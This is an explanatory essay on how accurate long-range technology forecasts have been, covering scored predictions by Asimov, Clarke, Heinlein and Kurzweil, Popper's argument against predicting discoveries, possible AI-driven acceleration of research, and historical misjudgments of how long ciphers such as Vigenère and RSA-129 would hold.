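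Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for horizons of 30 years or more. Its percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses. The last two columns of the table show the percentages if those cases are counted as wrong or as right.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Left out | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
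| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky considers Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov forecast that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Arb's own verdict is that the three "weren't great, but weren't terrible either" (Leech 2022, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*).

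Karnofsky cared about the answer because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and people often replied that nobody can foresee such things. He answers that people seem to get 40 to 50% of their interesting long-range predictions right, and he treats their habit of sounding too certain as a separate fault. He argues that forecasts about AI deserve serious attention even if they are only as good as Asimov's.

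Stricter scoring finds much lower accuracy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best test case because people have scored his predictions so differently. His business partner Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy and linked to a list of his predictions on Wikipedia. On a strict reading of that list, only 4 of the 59 predictions that can be scored (7%) came true. The same approach gives the physicist Michio Kaku 3% for roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Karnofsky cites two other reviews, which scored predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true or partly true as were false, but among those for 2019, false ones outnumbered true or partly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky calls this record something between "mediocre" and "fine".

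One of Heinlein's forecasts shows how the result can depend on the scoring rule. Around 1950 he predicted that by 2000 a continent-wide radar net, run by an electronic brain, would control all aircraft. A lenient scorer could mark this right because autopilots fly airliners for most of a journey and air traffic control depends on radar and computers. Human controllers still direct the traffic, however, so a scorer who takes "all" and "control" literally would mark it wrong. Arb first marked it right, then changed it to ambiguous after a reader objected, which removes it from Karnofsky's percentages. The reader still thought it a complete miss. The strict scorer has the better case here, because Heinlein himself wrote in 1980 that a fully automatic system ought to be built.

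Critics of Karnofsky's reading have found other forecasts that were scored generously. Arb's scorers counted as correct a passage that only asked whether computers would spoil professional sport and a remark that computers "may well" be used to foster creativity, though no outcome could have proved either false. The critics also object to crediting forecasters for boldness when the forecasts they got right were not bold. Kurzweil's few successes included the forecasts that the world economy would not collapse before 2019 and that deaf people would widely use cochlear implants.

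But strict scoring is biased against detailed forecasts. Kurzweil forecast that by 2009 people would use computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the last came true, so the whole forecast failed, although a vaguer forecast of smaller computers would have passed. If a forecast has five parts, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, all five will be right only about a third of the time.

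As the table shows, a writer's score changes by about 10 to 20 percentage points depending on how near misses are treated. That is far too little to explain the gap between 45% and 7%. Most of the gap must come from how strictly the scorers read each sentence and from whom they scored, since Kurzweil is the only writer both sides scored.

Karnofsky's case also depends on the difficulty ratings, since getting half of a set of easy predictions right would be unimpressive. Hard predictions should fail more often than easy ones, and Heinlein's did. He got 1 of his 17 hard predictions right and 18 of the other 43. But Clarke got 14 of his 24 hard predictions right and only 115 of the other 253. This may be due to chance, or to hindsight, since scorers who already know that a prediction came true can easily find it more prescient than they would have at the time.

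Newer work has tried using AI for the scoring. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave OpenAI's model o1 a newspaper article by Asimov from which Arb had taken 14 predictions. The model identified ten of them and gave seven of those the same mark as Arb. Its marks tended to be harsher than Arb's. Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the marks closer to Arb's, which partly explains the agreement. Much stronger models than o1 now exist, and using them to score many old books should be inexpensive. People still have to choose the scoring rule, but a model can apply it consistently to thousands of forecasts, which no panel has done.

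### Why the percentages don't compare

| Scored by | Forecasts | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Panel's average mark is "okay" or better | 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Dated technical events | Event comes within 30% of the horizon | 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | Same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Partial credit; one tested system anywhere is enough | 76% |
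| Arb, as reported by Karnofsky | 458 | Judged right, leaving out near misses | 32% to 47% |

The forecasts by Army writers of the 1990s and those by Kahn and Wiener were apparently scored by different standards, so this table doesn't show that the Army writers saw further. For example, Albright's panel rated mining and excavation with nuclear explosives among the four worst forecasts. In the early 1970s, however, the Soviet Union set off nuclear charges to break up ore and to dig part of a canal. That makes the forecast true under Kott and Perconti's rule, which accepts experimental use anywhere in the world. Albright's judges were presumably asking whether the practice had caught on.

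The 30% rule can be harsh in a different way, because it turns every forecast into a forecast of a date. The 1978 forecast of women's employment in Canada failed under it because a 12-year horizon allowed an error of only 3.6 years.

Even with identical scoring rules, the percentages would reflect how hard the forecasts were. Only Mullins calculated a baseline, which was the success rate expected from blind guessing. Almost none of these forecasts came with a probability, unlike Tetlock's 25-year forecasts on world politics.

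Some findings recur despite the different rules, most clearly that forecasts about information technology do better than others. Kott and Perconti found an average mark of 0.87 for sensing, command and electronic warfare, against 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than the rest, though they could not explain why from their data. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow. All three comparisons cover the same few decades of rapid progress in computing, so they don't show that information technology will always be easier to forecast.

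In the larger collections where scorers gave no partial credit and the forecasts were mostly about things that would happen, roughly between one-seventh and one-half came true. That is well short of the confidence Kahn and Wiener expressed, but too high to dismiss as luck, at least for the collections with a reasonable spread of subjects. The strict readings of Kurzweil and Kaku, at 7% and 3%, are exceptions.

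### From 30 years to 150

These scores give a rough ceiling on the accuracy of 150-year forecasts. A forecast for 2176 can go wrong because of anything that happens by 2056 or in the 120 years after that. Errors sometimes cancel, as they did in James Stevens's population forecast, but forecasters can't count on that. For the same kind of question and the same precision, average accuracy at 150 years should therefore be no better than at 30. The ceiling doesn't apply to predictions that something will happen by a given date, because a later date allows more time. For example, "People will land on Mars by 2176" is safer than "People will land on Mars by 2056".

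The scored collections disagree about how far below the ceiling the true figure lies. If the decline that Fye and colleagues found continued, accuracy would reach zero long before 150 years, whereas a third of forecasts would still succeed if Mullins's flat rate continued. That success rate would mean very little, because under the 30% rule a forecast for 2176 would count as a success if the event came at any time between 2131 and 2221.

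A 150-year forecast would also have to answer different questions. Lasers, satellites and business computers all existed when Kahn and Wiener wrote, and most of their best forecasts were about the spread of technologies that engineers could already build. Over 150 years, much of what matters may depend on discoveries that nobody has made, and a scoring method that leaves out unforeseen technologies can't measure how much forecasters miss by not foreseeing them. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected probabilities in 2022 for events as late as 2100, so even its longest forecasts will test accuracy over only 78 years.

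## Why do technology forecasts go wrong?

Capable people with good data have made the same few mistakes about technology for well over a century. They expect a trend to continue for too long or to end too soon. They ask whether engineers can build a machine but forget to ask who will pay for it. Most of these mistakes are avoidable in principle, but failing to foresee a discovery may not be.

### Trends that stopped and trends that restarted

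In 1991 the fastest processors in personal computers ran at about 50 megahertz, or 50 million steps a second. By 2001 they ran at 2 gigahertz, forty times as fast. That year's edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, the chip industry's shared technical plan, forecast that growth would slow somewhat but continue, reaching nearly 29 gigahertz in 2016. Processors on sale in 2016 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

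The roadmap had extended an exponential trend past its limit, which was heat. A chip's power use rises with its clock speed and with the square of its voltage. As long as engineers could lower the voltage with each generation, they could raise the speed without overheating the chip. By about 2005 they could lower the voltage very little further, because smaller transistors leaked current even when switched off.

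Some well-known examples of this mistake are not failed forecasts. *What we got wrong*, a review by the European Union's security think tank, EUISS, includes a 1983 article on marriage. It said that if the share of married American women aged 25 to 44 in the workforce kept rising at its 1960–1980 pace, it would reach the married men's 97.1% in fifteen years. The rise stopped well short of that in the 1990s, but the sentence was a conditional projection, not a forecast that the pace would continue. EUISS also quotes *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 computer study, as predicting a collapse "sometime before the year 2010", but the book gives no such date. As quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Has Futurism Failed?*, it said the world would reach its limits within a hundred years if current trends continued, so it can't be proved wrong before 2072.

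The opposite mistake is to assume that the limit of one technology is also the limit of the job it does. The English mathematician Charles Babbage spent much of his life on a mechanical computer, but nobody could make its gears precisely enough. About 1883, twelve years after his death, a biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility forever. Arthur C. Clarke, in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), describes Babbage as two technological revolutions ahead of his time. Better machine tools would have given him a working but slow computer, and electronics then made calculation thousands or millions of times faster without gears. Something similar happened on a smaller scale after 2005, when heat had stalled clock speeds but computing power kept growing because chip designers put several processors on each chip. A forecaster who correctly foresaw the heat limit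 could still have been wrong about computers.

Forecasts that a resource will run out often fail in this way. EUISS reports a 1937 estimate that the world's oil would last 15 years and a 1972 estimate that it would last 40. It says the current estimate is that oil will run out in about 2070. The early estimates could not include fields that nobody had found or that drillers could not yet reach.

### Cost, demand and time

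In the 1960s the US Federal Aviation Administration expected a market for about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. The technology worked, and from 1976 Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound. But it burned a lot of fuel per passenger, and many countries would not allow its sonic boom over land. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and the last retired in 2003.

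Clarke made the same mistake about food. In a talk around the time of the first Moon landings, he said that three percent of the world's oil could supply all the protein people needed, and that the first fairly large plants for making it already existed. The chemistry worked, but oil prices then quadrupled in 1973–74, regulators raised safety concerns, and few people wanted to eat the product.

Forecasters who consider cost can still go wrong by treating today's cost as permanent. A few years after the first powered flights, the astronomer William Pickering dismissed giant passenger aircraft crossing the Atlantic, arguing that only someone rich enough to own a yacht could afford the trip. He also calculated that an aircraft that flew at 40 miles an hour on 30 horsepower would need 30 × (100/40)³, or about 470 horsepower, to reach 100 miles an hour, because the power required rises with the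 cube of the speed. His arithmetic was right, but he wrongly assumed that aircraft engines would stay small and aircraft inefficient.

Even a technology that people want and can eventually afford takes time to spread. Clarke expected that within ten years homes would have a console with a screen, a camera and a computer keyboard, through which people could exchange pictures and text with anyone else. He described it very well, but it took two or three times as long. The main parts existed, and the American telephone company AT&T began selling a video telephone in 1970, but hardly anyone bought it. It took until 2000 for half of American households to have a computer, and until 2001 for half to have internet access.

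Fye et al. and Mullins both found that some technologies arrive earlier than forecast. EUISS gives mobile phones and television as examples. Adding twenty years to every forecast would therefore not solve the problem.

### A new machine in an old society

A forecast can look absurd within a generation if it changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was. In the late 1870s the chief engineer of the British Post Office told a parliamentary inquiry that Americans might need the telephone, but Britain had plenty of messenger boys. He had compared the telephone with the only service he knew that did the same job. Early critics of the car did not expect anyone to build roads for it. Clarke recalls them saying that it would have limited use because there were no good roads outside the cities.

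Clarke told these stories as a warning and then made the same mistake. He suggested that by 2001 trained apes, more intelligent than any living chimpanzee, might do the housework, so that "the housewife of 2001" would not need to envy her great-grandmother for having servants. He assumed that women would still be housewives, but by 2001 most married American women had paid jobs, a change that EUISS says no futurist foresaw.

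Clarke also argued that cities were doomed because people would be able to meet by screen from anywhere. The share of the world's people living in towns and cities has since risen from a little over a third in 1970 to more than half, though his deadline is about 2100, so he may yet be right. He assumed that people gather in cities mainly to exchange information. If they also go there for better jobs, company or a choice of partners, meeting by screen need not empty the cities.

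The same problem affects forecasts of leisure. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the sociologist Daniel Bell and others expected automation to produce a "leisure society". Like Keynes before them, they could more easily estimate how much work machines would save than how people would use the savings.

### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Clarke described two kinds of mistake made by people who call something impossible. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but does not follow them to their conclusion. In a failure of imagination, the facts that matter are still undiscovered, and the forecaster does not consider that they might exist.

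Arthur C. Clarke's best example of a failure of nerve is a 1926 paper by A. W. Bickerton, a professor who wrote popular books on science. Bickerton calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth's gravity. Nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he knew, holds less than 1,500 calories per gram, so he concluded that it could not even lift itself to the Moon. But a rocket burns nearly all its fuel close to the Earth and passes the energy to a much smaller payload. With a tenth of the required energy per gram, the rocket needs at least ten grams of fuel for every gram it delivers, and in practice many more. Bickerton had also picked the wrong fuel, since kerosene with liquid oxygen holds more energy for its weight. Rocket pioneers had published all of this years earlier.

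In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told the Senate that a 3,000-mile rocket carrying an atomic bomb was "impossible for many years". Such a missile needed to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. Soviet engineers made the same calculation, built the rocket and flew it in 1957. Bush was right that nobody could build one in 1945, and 12 years is arguably "many years", but he was wrong to tell the Senate that planners could ignore it.

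Clarke's first example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote of the heavenly bodies in 1835 that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". Within about 25 years, chemists were identifying elements in the Sun from the colours missing from its light. Clarke's other example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus and mocked the idea of getting useful energy from it. The first nuclear chain reaction took place five years after his death and depended on uranium fission, which nobody knew about while he was alive.

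Clarke goes too far in thinking that no one could have foreseen either discovery, because in both cases somebody had part of the answer. Joseph von Fraunhofer had mapped the dark lines in sunlight two decades before Comte wrote, although he could not explain them. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, after reading a newspaper report of Rutherford's remarks, but did not know which element would sustain one. A cautious forecaster could have written that the discoveries were not yet possible, instead of ruling them out forever.

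Clarke's examples also come only from sceptics who were wrong. He did not count the scientists who correctly rejected perpetual-motion machines, so he had no data to support his well-known law that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". No one can test his claim that whatever is theoretically possible will happen if people want it enough, because any failure could mean that they didn't want it enough. His distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is still useful. Better calculation can correct a failure of nerve, but Comte could not have calculated the composition of the stars from the facts known in 1835.

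### Can anyone foresee a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that this limit applies to history as a whole. His target in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) was "historicism", his name for theories, such as Marx's, that claim to have found laws of history and to predict its course from them. Popper summed up his argument in five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
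2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism has set itself an impossible aim.

The argument depends mostly on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that if we could know today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. He also offered a formal proof. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. Suppose a computer tries to work out in January which theorem it will prove in December, and how. It would have to go through the reasoning that leads to the proof, so it would have the proof in January. A faster machine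 might predict what a slower one will find, but the society that has both machines would then have the result early, and it still could not predict what the faster machine will find. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought this part of Popper's case reasonable when he reviewed the book containing the proof for the London Review of Books.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short defence is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever we don't know yet, then we can't know it now, but that doesn't prove there will be any. Similarly, students can't know the answers to exam questions they don't know the answers to, but it doesn't follow that the exam contains such questions. This is a good objection to Popper's claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons". It helps a forecaster much less, because the history of science gives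 strong evidence that unexpected discoveries will continue, and the article also considers this likely.

A bigger weakness in Popper's argument is that people can know that something will be discovered without knowing what it will be. Anyone can safely forecast that by 2176 someone will have calculated more digits of pi than anyone has in 2026, without knowing any of the new digits. Early in the twentieth century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. Popper's argument rules out foreseeing the content of a discovery in full, but many other forecasts remain possible.

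Physical limits can still be forecast. Rozov (1997), in *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, notes that general laws set absolute bounds on what can happen, as the conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion. If nothing travels faster than light, a message to the nearest star and back will still take more than eight years in 2176, whatever anyone invents. But a forecaster has to apply the law to the right thing, and Bickerton applied a sound law of physics to the fuel instead of the payload.

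Popper's argument also allows forecasts from aggregate trends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he accepted that trends exist and can be useful, but denied that they are laws, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. He thought that long-range prediction works for eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these. Rozov replies that researchers can look for the limits within which a trend holds. For example, the trend in chip speeds depended on falling voltage, so an engineer who knew that had reason to expect the trend to end and could watch voltage for signs of it.

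Forecasters can also still estimate probabilities over long periods. Suppose a science has about a 2% chance each year of a discovery that overturns the whole field. The chance of at least one such discovery in 150 years is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. A forecaster can then be confident that a 2026 textbook in that science will be badly out of date by 2176, without knowing which chapter will be wrong.

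Popper wrote that his argument does not rule out forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions, and that it applies only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, uses this against admirers of Popper who think all predictions about people are worthless. We correctly predict, for example, that a landlord will be annoyed if the rent stops. The importance of the argument therefore depends on the question and how far ahead we are forecasting. New knowledge will hardly affect next month's rent, but it could affect almost anything about work, war or medicine in 2176.

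### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast is new knowledge, and people may act on it in ways that make it wrong. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) suggests that this happened to Marx's prediction that capitalism would drive its workers to revolution. Capitalists read him and had good reason to change their practices before the revolution came. This is plausible but hard to test, since Marx may simply have been wrong about where wages were heading.

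The clearest self-defeating forecast concerns the ozone layer. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. Governments agreed in 1987 to restrict them, the amount in the air later began to fall, and the worst damage never came. The warning that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 is a less clear case. EUISS counts it as a success because technicians fixed the fault in time, whereas The Wilson Quarterly reports only that people waited anxiously and nothing happened. Countries that had prepared much less, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, so at least some of the work was probably unnecessary. A warning is much easier to judge if forecasters state what will happen unless people act, and what action would be enough.

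A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. From the early 1990s the American chip industry, later joined by companies from Europe and Asia, published a roadmap based on this trend. It set out how small chip features should be in each coming generation, by what year, and what the industry still had to invent to get there.

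No company could have kept to that schedule alone. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and measuring equipment from many suppliers, each of which has to start spending years in advance. A supplier can end up without customers if it is ready too early or too late. The roadmap gave them all a date to aim for, and chipmakers who feared that their rivals would meet it tried to finish before them. In the late 1990s they moved faster than the roadmap's schedule.

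Agreeing on a forecast can help make it come true, but it cannot remove a physical limit. The semiconductor industry used its roadmap to plan for smaller transistors and 29-gigahertz processors, but achieved only the smaller transistors. Its members stopped updating the roadmap in 2016. Forecasts are also least likely to fulfil themselves over a century, because people must keep working towards the forecast date, and few organisations plan 150 years ahead.

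### Will AI speed up discovery?

Popper's argument is about what will be discovered, but a 150-year forecast also depends on how fast discoveries come. In the talk where he forecast the home console, Clarke also said that ultra-intelligent machines would probably exist by 2001 and that "all bets are off" once they did. He was wrong about the date, but by 2026 AI systems were making discoveries of their own.

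The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version. The models also solved problems that no human had. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about the least space in which a needle can turn. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before.

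AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. If that 26% had taken no human time, and the rest had taken as long as before, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to remove 90% of the human time. The remaining human work therefore limits the speed-up, although the real gain could be larger because this calculation leaves out experiments that nobody would have run without AI.

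In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say they think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress, measured by the pace of the past hundred years, within a decade. Their organisation, Forethought, says that this could begin before 2030. Forethought estimates that the total amount of thinking AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, faster than any human workforce could grow. Once AI can stand in for human researchers, even much slower growth would add an enormous amount of research effort. The argument therefore does not depend on AI systems improving themselves in a runaway loop, or on the supply of computing power continuing to grow.

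Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps, and argue that adoption can go only as fast as people and institutions change. They use electricity as a precedent. Factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work.

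The 2026 evidence partly supports each side. Mathematics has advanced at a speed consistent with MacAskill and Moorhouse's view, but it is also the field with the fewest obstacles, since a computer can check a proof in hours and nobody has to build, test or license anything. Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports census figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use it, and in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit had not risen from 37%.

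The disagreement is about how much of the time between an idea and its use is spent thinking. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials and approval. Making the thinking ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 8.2. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that AI and robots will eventually speed up physical work too, including building factories and more robots. That could well happen, but evidence from mathematics can't show how soon.

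If they are right, calendar years are a poor guide to the difficulty of a 150-year forecast. One decade with a century's progress in it, plus 140 years at the old pace, would bring 240 years of progress by 2176. Forecasting 2176 from 2026 would then be like forecasting 2026 from 1786. If the faster pace lasted all 150 years, the world would make 1,500 years of progress. Past rates of invention and adoption would then be little help in forecasting, and physical limits would matter much more, because engineers would reach them sooner.

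If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, past rates of adoption remain usable, and a forecaster can say something about the 2050s from what is in laboratories and early products today. But 150 years is long enough for nearly four successive changes as slow as electrification, and the last may depend on something nobody has discovered yet.

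## Why were estimates of how long codes would hold so wrong?

A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, and anyone who relies on one is forecasting that nobody without the key will be able to read the message for as long as its secrecy matters. Whether that forecast holds depends on how fast attackers can calculate and whether they find a shortcut. People have usually predicted the speed of machines fairly well. Their worst errors came from shortcuts they did not foresee, the kind of new knowledge that Popper thought nobody could predict.

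### Easy to multiply, slow to factor

The best-documented forecasts concern RSA, a cipher that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1977. It uses prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided exactly only by 1 and themselves. Multiplying the primes 89,681 and 96,079 on paper takes a few minutes, with 25 small multiplications and some adding, and gives 8,616,460,799. Finding the two primes from that product takes much longer. One way is to divide it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but that means trying about 8,700 primes before reaching 89,681.

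The gap between the work of multiplying and the work of factoring grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 64-digit primes takes about 4,100 small multiplications, which a computer does in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding those primes again by dividing their product by every smaller prime would take more than 10⁶⁰ divisions. Faster methods exist, but no published method makes factoring nearly as easy as multiplying on any machine available in 2026, and nobody has proved that such a method is impossible.

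A toy example shows how RSA uses this. The owner of a key picks two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, along with another number, 3. To send the message "4", anyone can raise it to the power 3, which gives 64, and send the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 31. The owner raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides the result, 27,512,614,111, by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This recovers the message because 3 × 7, or 21, is one more than (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. To find the 7, an eavesdropper needs the 20, and to get the 20 she has to factor 33. Real keys in 2026 typically use a product of 2,048 bits (binary digits), or 617 decimal digits.

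An attacker might also find a way to read messages without factoring. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul assume that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring, but note that nobody has proved it.

### The indecipherable cipher

People misjudged ciphers long before anyone built one from primes. In 1553 the Italian Giovan Battista Bellaso described what is now called the Vigenère cipher, after a French diplomat. The sender writes a keyword repeatedly above the message, and each keyword letter sets how far to move the letter below it along the alphabet. With the keyword ROCK, THE at the start of a message becomes KVG. R is 17 places after A, so T moves forward 17 places, past Z to K.

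Codebreakers solved simpler ciphers by counting letters, since E is the most common letter in English. That method failed against this cipher because it turns E into different letters in different places. Trying every keyword was also hopeless, because there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, possible ten-letter keywords, and testing one a second would take about 4.5 million years. The French called the cipher *le chiffre indéchiffrable*, the indecipherable cipher.

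The cipher is weak because its keyword repeats. If THE appears again 40 letters later, it becomes KVG again, because 40 is a multiple of the keyword's four letters. An attacker who finds repeats 40 and 28 letters apart can guess that the keyword's length divides both numbers, which leaves four or two. If it is four, every fourth letter has moved by the same amount, so the attacker can again count letters within each of the four groups. For a ten-letter keyword, the attacker solves ten separate shifts with 26 possibilities each, which leaves 260 possibilities to check instead of 141 trillion.

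Charles Babbage, the designer of the mechanical computer, broke such ciphers around 1854 but did not publish his method. Friedrich Kasiski, a retired Prussian officer, published one in 1863. Skilled codebreakers had solved occasional messages earlier, often by guessing the keyword, but for most users the cipher had worked for three centuries. Some people went on trusting it, including Lewis Carroll, who told readers of a children's magazine in 1868 that nobody could decipher such a message without the keyword.

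### Jevons's number

In *The Principles of Science* (1874), William Stanley Jevons asked which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799. "I think it unlikely that anyone but myself will ever ..." he wrote. He believed that the only way to find them was to try one prime after another, which would take a good human calculator many weeks. That estimate was about right for his method, since 8,700 divisions at two minutes each would take 290 hours, or about seven working weeks.

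But Pierre de Fermat had described another method in the 1640s. The solver looks for a square number that exceeds the product by another square. The first whole number whose square is larger than Jevons's number is 92,825. Going up one at a time from there, the 56th try succeeds:

92,880² − 8,616,460,799 = 10,233,601 = 3,199²

The factors are then 92,880 − 3,199 and 92,880 + 3,199, or 89,681 and 96,079. Fermat's method is this fast only because Jevons had picked two primes close together. Charles Busk published the factors in 1889, 15 years after the challenge. In 1903 the mathematician Derrick Norman Lehmer presented them again, saying he thought someone had found them before but did not know who. Jevons had estimated the work for one slow method and treated it as the only one. He had also printed the problem in a book, which made it likely that somebody would try it.

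### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

In 1976 the number theorist Richard Guy made a more careful forecast, writing that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored numbers of about 80 digits "without special form" before the end of the century. The forecast is easy to check because it gives a size, a deadline and a standard, though no probability. Lenstra and Verheul date the first factorisation of a 100-digit number to 1988. In *Recent progress and prospects for integer factorisation algorithms*, Brent (2000) described factoring 100-digit numbers as routine by April 2000 and credited both faster computers and better methods.

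The year after Guy's remark, the inventors of RSA set a challenge in Martin Gardner's Scientific American column. They published a 129-digit product of two secret primes, now called RSA-129, along with a message encrypted with it, and offered $100 to the first person to decrypt the message. Rivest had written to Gardner that factoring a 125-digit number of this kind would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best known method. He assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers, and find the remainder after dividing by a third such number, in a billionth of a second.

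Atkins, Graff and two colleagues, who helped organise the eventual solution, later tried to reconstruct this figure in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. Rivest no longer remembered how he had arrived at it. They calculated that a computer doing a billion multiplications a second for 40 quadrillion years would do about 1.3 × 10³³ in total. The fastest method with a published analysis in 1977 was probably John Pollard's "rho" method, which needs about 2√p rounds of two multiplications each to find a prime factor p. A 63-digit prime is at most 10⁶³, so the method would need at most about 4 × √10⁶³, or 1.3 × 10³², multiplications. This is a tenth of Rivest's figure, so he may have miscounted the zeros.

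The slip mattered far less than the improvement in factoring methods. In the mid-1980s Hendrik Lenstra invented the elliptic curve method, which would have a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 after about 5 × 10¹⁵ multiplications.

| Estimate | Multiplications | Time on Rivest's imaginary machine |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's figure (125 digits) | 1.3 × 10³³ | 40 quadrillion years |
| The same with one zero fewer | 1.3 × 10³² | 4 quadrillion years |
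| Elliptic curve method (129 digits) | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 months |

The machine is the same in every row, so faster computers explain none of the difference. Two months is 240 quadrillion times shorter than Rivest's estimate. If he did slip by one zero, better methods account for a factor of 24 quadrillion and the slip accounts for the remaining factor of ten.

Much of the gap closed within a year. The 1978 paper by RSA's inventors used a formula for a newer method, the linear sieve, which gives e^√(ln n × ln ln n) steps to factor a number n. For RSA-129 that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or 19 years at a billion a second. The figure is rough because the formula leaves out a correction term and the method's final stage.

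Nobody had Rivest's machine, and on a good workstation of 1994 the elliptic curve method would have taken more than 15,000 years. Atkins and colleagues used a different method, the quadratic sieve, which extends Fermat's idea. To factor 1,649, for example, the solver divides 41² by it, which leaves 32, and then 43², which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80², so (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. 41 × 43 itself leaves 114, and 114 − 80 = 34. The solver then looks for a factor that 34 shares with 1,649 and finds 17. The other factor is 97.

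Thousands of computers can collect useful remainders separately, and one large machine can then work out which to combine. About 600 volunteers ran the program on more than 1,600 machines, including a couple of fax machines, and gathered 8.4 million results in less than 220 days. A supercomputer spent 45 hours on the combinations. The first three it tried were useless, but on 2 April 1994 the fourth gave the two primes. The message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage". (An ossifrage is a bearded vulture.)

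Rivest claimed less than readers inferred from his figure. It was a projection of how long the best known method would take on a stated machine, and he did not predict when the number would be factored. His letter set an expiry date for the prize, 1 April 1982, which the column left out and everyone involved forgot. Nobody won it before then. But the inventors also believed that nobody would ever recover the message, and that was a forecast, as was the column's title, *A new kind of cipher that would take millions of years to break*. Gardner hedged by opening with Edgar Allan Poe's remark that human ingenuity cannot make a cipher that human ingenuity cannot solve.

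### Short extrapolations that worked

Short extrapolations within one factoring method were much more accurate. Researchers measured the work in mips years, where one mips year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions a second. Factoring a 116-digit number with the quadratic sieve had taken about 400 mips years, and from this they predicted that a 120-digit number would take 950. It took about 825. Extending that result to 129 digits gives 4,200, and factoring RSA-129 took between 4,000 and 6,000.

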